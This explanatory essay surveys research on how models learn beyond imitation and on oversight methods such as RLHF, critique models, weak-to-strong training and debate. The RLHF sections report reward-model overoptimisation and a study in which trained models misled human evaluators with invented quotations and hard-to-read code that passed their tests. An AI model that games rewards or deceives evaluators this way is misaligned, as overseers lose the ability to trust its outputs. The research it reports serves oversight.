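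Interpolation, the third, combines what different people know. Cunningham gives an algebraic example, which one can restate with house prices. Suppose agent A has only sold houses with garages, at £400,000 with a garden and £360,000 without. Agent B has only sold houses with gardens, at £400,000 with a garage and £380,000 without. Neither has sold a house that lacks both. A model that has read both agents' records can work out the price, provided each feature adds the same amount whether or not the other is there:

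$$360{,}000 + 380{,}000 - 400{,}000 = 340{,}000.$$

Neither agent could have calculated this alone, because A doesn't know what a garage is worth and B doesn't know what a garden is worth. But the answer depends on the proviso. If buyers particularly dislike houses with neither a garage nor a garden, the true price will be lower than £340,000, and nobody can learn this from the records until such a house is sold.

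A model might also have better prior assumptions than people do. If it learned from astronomical records, it might pick up a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. Cunningham adds that the model's answer would then depend on how the question is worded. If a user asks where Venus will be on 16 June, the model should give the answer a person would give, but if the user types the beginning of an observation record for that date, the model should predict what the observer saw, and could use the cycle to do so. So a model could have learned more about a domain from recorded outcomes than its answers to direct questions show.

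The last mechanism is tacit knowledge. People can often recognise a persuasive text or an attractive picture without being able to produce one. A model that has learned to predict their judgements can search for one they would rate highly, though this relies more on critique than on imitation.

Cunningham also describes when an imitator does worse than people. If people write down only some of what they have observed, the model has less information than they do. If they write confidently about things they haven't observed, the model learns their guesses along with their knowledge. Astrology is an example, since most people who write about it presumably believe in it. In 2023 he couldn't find a clear example of a model beating people through better priors, or a well-defined question that only a model could answer.

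### Eleven judges

The benefit of averaging is easy to calculate. Suppose 11 people each answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are:

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.6^k \, 0.4^{11-k} \approx 0.75.$$

With 101 people, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each person were right only 40% of the time, voting would reduce accuracy, and the majority of 11 people would be right about 25% of the time.

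Independence is essential. Suppose a shared misconception makes everyone wrong on a fifth of the questions, and each person is independently right 75% of the time on the rest. Each person is still right 60% of the time. A majority of 11 is right 77% of the time, about as often as before, so you couldn't tell from a small group's score whether its members' errors were independent. But adding more people can't raise the majority's score above 80%, because everyone gets the same fifth wrong.

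Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested in *Transcendence* whether a model that imitates weak chess players can benefit in this way. They took about a billion human games from the website Lichess, written in ordinary chess notation, and trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each model had 50 million weights and learned to predict the next character. The training text contained moves and results, but not the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

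A model that imitates perfectly can't beat the best player it learned from. If it copies an equal mixture $\bar{f}$ of $k$ players $f_1, \dots, f_k$, its expected reward is the average of theirs:

$$R(\bar{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

To get a majority vote from the model, the user has to lower its temperature, which controls how random its choices are. If the model gives a move probability $p$, then at temperature $\tau$ it plays that move with a probability proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$. For example, a model that plays three moves 50%, 30% and 20% of the time at $\tau = 1$ plays them about 87%, 11% and 2% of the time at $\tau = 0.25$. At $\tau = 0.001$ it practically always plays the first. If the right move is the most common choice and the other players blunder in different ways, a low temperature removes the blunders.

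The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think that players at that level vary less in their choices, so a vote among their moves removes fewer random mistakes. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. To check this, they measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions and found that variety fell as the rating limit rose. The measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely recur.

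The gain came mainly from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, the lowest temperature raised the expected chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, presumably those where a beginner is likely to blunder. Zhang and colleagues say this is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't. The model still played better than every player in its data, and it needed no feedback from chess beyond what was in the records.

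In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the work to errors that people share. They invented a world of fictional people and places, gave simulated experts partly wrong beliefs about it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. When errors were independent, a model trained on 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts could answer over 80% of questions correctly. On a typical question, only about 20 of the 100 experts gave the right answer, but it was still the most common one because the other 80 were spread across many wrong answers.

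When the non-experts on a subject share a misconception, the model has to rely on who writes about what. For two experts $a$ and $b$, let $r_x$ be how well each answers question $x$, and let $g$ be the probability that a text about $x$ comes from each of them. Abreu and colleagues prove that a model imitating the mixture can outperform both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a) - r_x(b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0.$$

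The theorem requires that people who write more about a subject tend to know more about it. This formalizes Cunningham's point about astrology. In the simulations, the model became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about their own subjects, even if each knew only 1% of the facts.

Interpolation was much harder. The test questions joined two facts that no single expert knew together. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another where the founder was born. A larger model with a billion weights had learned nearly all the single facts, but it answered only 34% of the joined questions correctly, while a simple shortcut got 20%. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, it got over 60%. So a model may contain all the necessary information without being able to combine it, and more computation when answering can partly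 fix this.

### Boards inside lists of moves

A model could do fairly well at chess notation by averaging moves without representing the board. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model trained on Othello games represents the board. In Othello, players place discs on an eight-by-eight grid and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line, so whether a move is legal depends on the colours of discs all over the board. The model, Othello-GPT, learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. It was not given the rules or the fact that the squares form a grid.

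The model's preferred next move was illegal only about 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy did almost as well on games with the missing opening.

They then trained small networks called probes to read the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. The probes got about 1.7% of squares wrong. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so they tested whether Othello-GPT uses the board by altering the activations until the probe read one disc as the other colour. The model's predictions mostly switched to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when that board couldn't arise in a real game.

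*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports a similar result for a model trained on chess notation. The model represented the board and also estimated the players' skill, which helped it predict the next move because strong and weak players move differently. Shifting the model's activations in the direction of higher skill raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times. So the model had learned from its text how better players move, but didn't always play that way by default.

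These experiments refute the idea that a model can learn only surface patterns from sequences of symbols. Othello-GPT has a world model that is adequate for legal play, but it can't learn which player wins from lists of random moves. In reverse Othello, the player with fewer discs at the end wins, yet two players who move at random are as likely to produce any given list of moves as they are in the ordinary game. The same is true of the two versions of tic-tac-toe.

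### The taxi model

Checking whether a model suggests legal moves is a weak test of whether it has learned a domain. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. If the grid is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, will suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

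They proposed two stricter tests. The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether, when two sequences lead to different states, the model allows some continuation after one that it rules out after the other. Because the continuations can be many moves long, a program that picks columns at random can't pass both tests.

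They applied these tests to models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gives a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as north or south-west. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. The table includes a test in which detours replaced the model's choice with the legal turn it considered least likely:

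| Training routes | Number of routes | Compression score (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes, 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 99% | 66% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 31 million | 0.05 | 96% | 64% | 0% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 51% |

All three models almost always gave a legal next turn, and the first found the shortest route 97% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the third model's routes, it had streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate and got a much better map. They concluded that the model was far from recovering the real map.

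The first two models failed as soon as they were forced off the routes they knew. People who take the shortest route rarely drive down the wrong street, so their routes reveal little about what to do there. In Othello, too, the model trained on random games did well on the new tests and coped with forced moves, whereas one trained on championship games failed at once. Both comparisons are somewhat unfair because the random data was also much larger. Still, they suggest that random play reveals more of the rules than skilled play does, which complements the suggestion from tic-tac-toe that skilled play reveals the players' goals.

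*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a version of the taxi experiment that used a model with 48 layers instead of 12 and about as many weights as the smaller of the original models. Adding layers improved results substantially, but widening them hardly helped. Part of the random-walk model's failure therefore probably came from its design and not from the routes.

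Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations and found a very accurate map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the model also represented the streets, they inserted the activation pattern for one intersection, gave the model a move, and checked which other intersection's pattern grew most. The correct neighbour's pattern grew most for about 77% of streets and was among the top five for 93%. They also changed the model's encoded position to an intersection next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model's next move then led to the destination in at least one trial, which suggests that it uses the map. The model also encoded the direction of its destination.

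The illegal turns happened mostly when the model lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of numbers, and on long, unusual journeys the signal for the current intersection weakens until another intersection's pattern can overpower it. The model may then pick a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the current one. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal or removed the interference, they usually cut the probability of an illegal turn by more than half. They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 the model failed, it had correctly represented both routes as reaching the same intersection. It failed because the continuations led it into unfamiliar situations.

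On the journeys behind the impossible map, the median distance from start to destination was 32 moves, compared with 9 in training. The hardest situations, at least 60 moves in and still 20 or more from the destination, made up 0.1% of training and 5.4% of the test. The model reached its destination on 81% of the test journeys and made an illegal turn on 8.5%. Its error rate per turn could still be very low, since an error rate of one in a thousand would produce at least one illegal turn in about 9% of 99-turn journeys.

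The model extracted the map from lists of directions alone, but it lacked practice in the situations its own journeys led to. Cunningham mentions this as a known weakness of imitation. The further a model strays from the situations its experts faced, the worse it does, and its errors take it further still. A system that acts during training gets practice in the situations its own actions lead to. Longer random walks might also have helped, but someone would have had to know that the model needed them.

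### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can get from accurate predictions to the law behind them. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies beyond orbits. Vafa and colleagues trained a model with 109 million weights on the successive positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect.

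They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, using the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system. It predicted the force at the remaining points poorly, although a simple method given the planets' true state did well with the same examples. In a larger test, they searched for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions of the strength of the force. They got a different formula for each sample of solar systems, including the cosine of a cosine of a mass, and none resembled Newton's.

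Part of this test asks for something that the orbits barely contain. By Newton's laws, a planet of mass $m$ at distance $r$ from a sun of mass $M$ accelerates at

$$a = \frac{F}{m} = \frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{GMm}{r^2} = \frac{GM}{r^2}.$$

The planet's mass cancels out, so a light planet and a heavier one follow practically the same path, even though the force on the heavier one is greater. No learner could find that difference from the paths alone. But this can't explain the whole failure. In the first test, Vafa and colleagues had rescaled the forces, which removes the effect of the planet's mass. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each visibly moves the other, and again got a nonsensical formula.

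Othello produced a similar result. Vafa and colleagues gave models many new tasks, with 100 examples of each, in which the answer depended only on the board. A model that relied on the board would tend to give different answers for different boards. On a measure of this tendency, where 1 is perfect, a transformer pretrained on Othello games scored 0.62 and an untrained one scored 0.84. When they trained models to output the whole board, the models often got discs wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. The overlapping patterns in the taxi model also tend to group places with the same legal moves. A model trained on prediction learns the distinctions that affect the next token and may blur the others.

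This is consistent with the probes that found a board in Othello-GPT, because a model can carry the board in its activations without relying on it when it learns something new from a few examples. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) still describes the reason the orbit model missed gravity as unclear. Vafa and colleagues point to earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravity from orbits. Newton himself had evidence beyond the positions of planets, including experiments with pendulums and falling bodies.

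### What text supplies and what it leaves out

A language model can read the law of gravity in thousands of textbooks, so it doesn't have to rediscover it. Descriptions have this great advantage whether they are in the pretraining data or in a game's manual included in the model's input. The orbit experiment is therefore better evidence about laws nobody has written down yet than about laws a model can read. For unwritten laws, a model trained only to predict can succeed without producing anything a scientist could use elsewhere.

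Recorded outcomes are more useful than Bender and Koller's octopus suggests. They also weaken Sutton's objection that imitation only teaches a model what people would say. But they are outcomes of actions that other people chose, often for reasons they didn't record. Suppose a hospital publishes notes on 200 patients, half of them severely ill, and doctors mostly gave a new drug to the severe cases:

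| | Received the drug | Survived | No drug | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Mild cases | 20 | 19 (95%) | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| All patients | 100 | 59 (59%) | 100 | 78 (78%) |

The drug helps both groups, but patients who received it died more often. A careful reader can work out that the drug helps if the notes mention how ill each patient was. Otherwise, the reader will probably conclude that the drug is harmful, and reading another million similar notes will only make them more confident.

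Records of skilled people's choices also tend to leave out mistakes and how to recover from them. Good drivers' routes don't show what to do after a wrong turn, and published proofs rarely include failed attempts. A model can fill some of these gaps by combining sources, as in the example of the two estate agents, but it can't use those same sources to check whether the assumption it relied on to combine them is true.

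The hospital could resolve this with a trial that assigns the drug at random. With the same mix of patients and the same survival rates, about 72% of those who received the drug would survive, compared with 60% of those who didn't. Someone has to run the trial, but it doesn't have to be the model. Once the doctors publish the results, the next model can learn from them.

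## From 2022: training on the judgement of people who know less

No trial can settle whether a summary is fair or an explanation is clear in the way a hospital trial can measure survival. Developers therefore ask people for their opinions and train models on those. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in late 2022. It relies on critique from evaluators who may know less about the subject than the model does.

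### Learning a backflip from comparisons

The method grew out of work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train programs on goals that nobody could write down as a reward, such as getting a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips. A good backflip is hard to define in terms of joint angles, and hard to demonstrate by working the joints yourself. But anyone who watches two short clips can say which looks more like a backflip.

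Three processes run at the same time:

1. The robot moves around in the simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the reward that a reward model predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. A person marks the better clip, calls them equal or skips the pair.
3. The reward model learns to predict these choices.

To get from choices to numbers, Christiano and colleagues used a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number, and these add up to totals $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

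$$\hat{P}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}.$$

Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The penalty in training is $-\log$ of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, much as in pretraining. The reward model learns numbers that make the recorded choices likely, without being given scores for individual clips. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because the formula alone gives almost no probability to a mistaken choice between two very different clips.

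Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons, which the researchers judged themselves in less than an hour. *Preference Transformer* (2023) later produced double backflips from 300 comparisons, using a reward model that could count rotations because it took earlier moments into account.

Contractors who had only a one- or two-sentence description of the task also did well as judges. On eight standard robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were mixed. In a driving game, training on human feedback worked better than training on the score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. In Q*bert, the program never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

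The people who judged the backflip couldn't do one themselves, but they had all the information they needed, because they knew what a backflip was and could see the robot. Their judgements were the robot's only source of information about the goal. Christiano and colleagues even removed the signal that ends an attempt when a robot falls over, since it would have revealed that falling is bad. The robot learned the rest of the task, such as how its body responds to its motors, by moving around in the simulator, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what it did there. So the experiment shows that human judgement can supply the goal to a system that already has a tight feedback loop with its domain, but not that judgement can replace the loop.

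People also have to keep judging during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

Language models are trained the same way, except that the evaluator reads a question and picks between two answers instead of clips, and there is no simulator. When a model answers a medical question in training, no patient gets better or worse as a result. At this stage, the model can learn whether it was right only through the evaluators' opinions.

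### An AlphaGo trained on opinions

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had left OpenAI that year, asked what would have happened if DeepMind had trained AlphaGo on human preferences. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM*, he imagined people comparing pairs of Go positions and picking the one they liked better, about 100,000 times. A reward model would learn their preferences, and AlphaGo would learn to reach positions the reward model scored highly. Karpathy expected this to go badly because the preferences could be misleading. He also called such a reward model "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024) and thought that language models quickly learn to exploit it.

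Karpathy is probably right about Go, since human judges might well have marked down the unfamiliar corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero came to prefer. But the judges' reliability depends heavily on which positions they see. Anyone who knows the rules can score a finished game, so 100,000 comparisons of finished games would have given AlphaGo an outcome signal. Karpathy's judges can see the whole board, so they have all the relevant information, but they are unreliable because they have to assess unfinished games, which takes much of the same skill as playing well.

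Many language tasks don't end in a clear win or loss, as a game does. Karpathy asked how anyone would give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. He also wrote that nobody had convincingly demonstrated "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain at scale. Developers have since used RL heavily in mathematics and programming, where a verifier can check the answer, but tasks like telling a joke are still hard to reward objectively.

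### What a verdict is worth

An unreliable opinion still conveys some information, and one can calculate how much. Suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability $p$, and the errors are random. The most that one verdict can convey, in bits, is

$$C = 1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

For a judge who is right 75% of the time, this comes to $1 - 0.31 - 0.50 \approx 0.19$ bits, so it takes at least five or six such verdicts to convey as much as one error-free verdict. A judge who is right 60% of the time conveys at most 0.03 bits, and one who is right half the time conveys nothing.

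At 0.19 bits each, Karpathy's 100,000 comparisons could convey up to 19,000 bits, which is plenty for specifying a goal but not necessarily enough for learning to play Go. The backflip needed far less. If people answer at random 10% of the time and correctly otherwise, they are right 95% of the time, and 900 comparisons convey at most about 640 bits. That is about as much as 80 typed characters, so a short sentence might have been enough if Hopper could understand language.

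This calculation is encouraging for training on weak judgement, but it holds only if the judge's errors are random. Consider another judge who is also right 75% of the time, but who always picks the longer answer when he can't follow either, and is wrong whenever he does. Asking him again produces the same verdict. A learner that sees only his verdicts can't tell whether longer answers to hard questions are better or he merely prefers them, just as lists of random moves couldn't reveal which version of tic-tac-toe was being played. A reward model that predicted his verdicts perfectly would be wrong a quarter of the time. As with majority voting, adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes.

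Reinforcement learning can then do worse than one would expect from the 75%. The model looks for answers with high scores, and it may find them most easily on the questions the judge gets wrong.

### Optimising against a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this search goes wrong. Human judgements were too expensive for the purpose, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on the comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

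They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. To measure how far the answers had moved from the original model's, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 at $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 at $n = 60{,}000$. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gold scores closely followed

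$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy.

Both curves rise and then fall. The first peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the answers are no better than before any optimisation. The proxy's score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would think the answers were still improving. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000 and then confirmed it for $n$ up to 60,000.

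More comparisons and larger proxies led to higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, though its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what random error alone would do. If the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero, then an answer with proxy score $\hat{x}$ has an expected gold score of

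$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, half of every apparent gain is real, and a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. But the gold scores fell, so the proxies must have had a different kind of error, presumably including systematic mistakes that the optimisation could find.

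The gold model defined what counted as good, so it couldn't lack skill or information. The experiment therefore measures only what is lost when an imperfect copy replaces the evaluator. Training directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for the amount of preference data, and asks how far a developer can safely optimise against a given set of comparisons.

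### More convincing without being more correct

A perfect copy of the evaluators' judgement would still have its weaknesses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary preference training makes a model better at a task or only better at persuading people. They trained small models, with 7 billion weights each, on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs, which counted as correct if they passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

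For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check code with a few simple tests of their own. They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, at three minutes per answer, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs, at ten minutes per program. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

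| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models hardly became more correct in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. They were making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

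After training, the reading model made up more convincing evidence, including quotations with impressive statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and its wrong programs often passed them. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but 27% of the tests in the dataset, compared with 58% for the original model's attempt.

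As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward. Those models became more correct and misled people far less often, so the flawed reward probably caused the problem. But the programming reward was an outcome signal from a tight loop, since the programs did run and pass two tests. Its flaw was that the tests covered too little of the task.

The evaluators had all the relevant information, because the passage was on the screen and they could run the code, but they lacked time and perhaps skill. With an hour for each passage, they would surely have approved fewer wrong answers. Wen and colleagues didn't test this, or whether more capable evaluators would have been harder to mislead.

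### Help for the evaluators

Evaluators who miss flaws might do better if a model pointed them out. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to write comments on summaries. They asked people to list as many flaws in a summary as they could, and showed some of them eight comments from the model first. The people who saw the comments found about 50% more flaws, but they might have been accepting bad comments. So the researchers also had people write summaries and hide a flaw in each. Evaluators with the comments found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without, and the people who wrote the summaries judged about the same share of each group's objections valid (71% and 73%).

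These evaluators could read the original text and had no time limit, but they were told to read only as much as they needed, so they lacked attention more than information. The model sometimes recognised that an answer was bad but couldn't explain the flaw, and this gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models. In a related test, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model alone or people without it.

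OpenAI then tried the idea on real training data. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used preference training to make CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. Contractors put a subtle bug into a program that ChatGPT had written and described the bug. They then rated several critiques of the program, including whether each caught the bug. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train CriticGPT. They also used a search over CriticGPT's draft critiques to balance thoroughness against false alarms.

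Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse. A contractor judging comments on unfamiliar code may not know whether an obscure complaint is valid or what the comments have missed, but one who planted a bug in the code knows at least one right answer. McAleese and colleagues therefore dealt with the judges' lack of skill partly by giving them information that nobody else had.

Evaluators preferred CriticGPT's comments to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases with natural errors, and CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues thought the reviewers fell short mainly because they made fewer comments, and secondly because they didn't know particular software libraries. Some of the bugs were also hard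 to find.

CriticGPT also helped outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training data that a first evaluator had rated "flawless". When it objected to an answer, a person who reviewed the answer with its comments found a substantial problem in 24% of cases. Second evaluators without comments gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had already picked out, so the comparison isn't quite fair. CriticGPT invented bugs more often than people did, though people working with it invented them less often than it did alone. McAleese and colleagues didn't check whether training on the improved judgements produces a better model, because it would have cost too much. They warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases, which don't average out.

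### Weak supervisors and strong students

Another possibility is that a strong model will do well despite poor supervision. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with small language models as stand-ins for human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it answer new questions, and trained a much larger model on those partly wrong answers. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes their measure of success, the performance gap recovered, as

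$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

If the supervisor gets 60% right and the student it taught gets 70%, the student has improved on its supervisor by 10 points. If the same student would have got 80% after training on correct answers, it has recovered half the gap between 60% and 80%. A student that copied its supervisor, errors included, would recover none of it.

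The students almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language tasks, such as recognising the sentiment of a text, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing, while those with supervisors close to their own size could recover more than 40%. The task most relevant to RLHF was reward modelling, where the student has to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer. There, students usually recovered only about 10%.

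Burns and colleagues suggest that a capable student already has the relevant skill from pretraining, and the supervisor's labels only need to show it which task to do. A student that has read millions of reviews, for example, can already tell praise from complaint, and even labels with many errors can show it that this is the distinction to make. This would also explain why larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. Training this way works less well when the student hasn't already learned what the supervisor is trying to teach, which may have been the problem with chess and reward modelling.

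Recovery on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between supervisor and student when the training penalty included an extra term that rewarded the student for keeping to its own predictions, even against the labels. This helps if the student's predictions are for the right task. But if they are for ordinary tic-tac-toe and the supervisor is correctly labelling the misère version, the term will push the student away from correct labels. Using models of intermediate size, each of which taught the next, helped on chess but made little difference on language tasks and none on reward modelling.

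When the gap was wide, students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned to copy their supervisors' errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error that depend on how accurate and well calibrated the supervisor is, and warns against training for too long. In a test with images, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the recovered share fell steadily as the supervisor got weaker relative to the student. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that examines how the chance of successful oversight changes with the size of the gap.

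These supervisors lacked skill, but they had learned the right task because they were trained on correct answers. Burns and colleagues also acknowledge that their students had an advantage, because the students' pretraining text contained plenty of human work at the level they had to reach. A model that has to surpass people won't have examples like that.

### Judges who cannot see the text

A judge may also lack information that neither attention nor cleverness can supply, such as what happens in a story he hasn't read. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested whether two models that have read the story can inform him by arguing. They used questions from the same collection as Wen and colleagues, about science fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. The judge saw a question and two possible answers, but not the story.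 Each debater argued for a different answer over three rounds, so one was always defending the wrong answer. They compared debate with what they call consultancy, in which a single model argued for an answer that was right half the time, and the judge could question it.

Without help, model judges were right 48% of the time and people 60%. Consultancy raised accuracy to 54% for models and 78% for people, and debate raised it to 76% and 88%. A model that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed most of the gap between it and the model judges.

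Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to persuade the judge. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, because the advantage of defending the right answer grew, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Consultancy resembles Wen and colleagues' experiment, where a model also learned to win approval without an opponent. An opponent changes the incentives because it gains by exposing false claims.

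The debate experiments also used a simple verifier. When a debater quoted the story, a program checked the quotation against the text and marked it as verified or unverified, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations. The invented quotations that fooled Wen and colleagues' evaluators wouldn't have passed this check. The judges therefore had accurate excerpts from the story, chosen by two debaters with opposite aims. This kind of check needs an existing text to quote from, so it can't supply the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

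Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, with weaker models as judges. Several of these tasks, such as mathematics, needed no hidden text, so the judge's disadvantage was mainly a lack of skill. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was random. This is a fairly easy test for debate to pass, because half of those consultants argued unopposed for the wrong answer. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes the study as covering conditions where weak judges can assess stronger models and others where they cannot.

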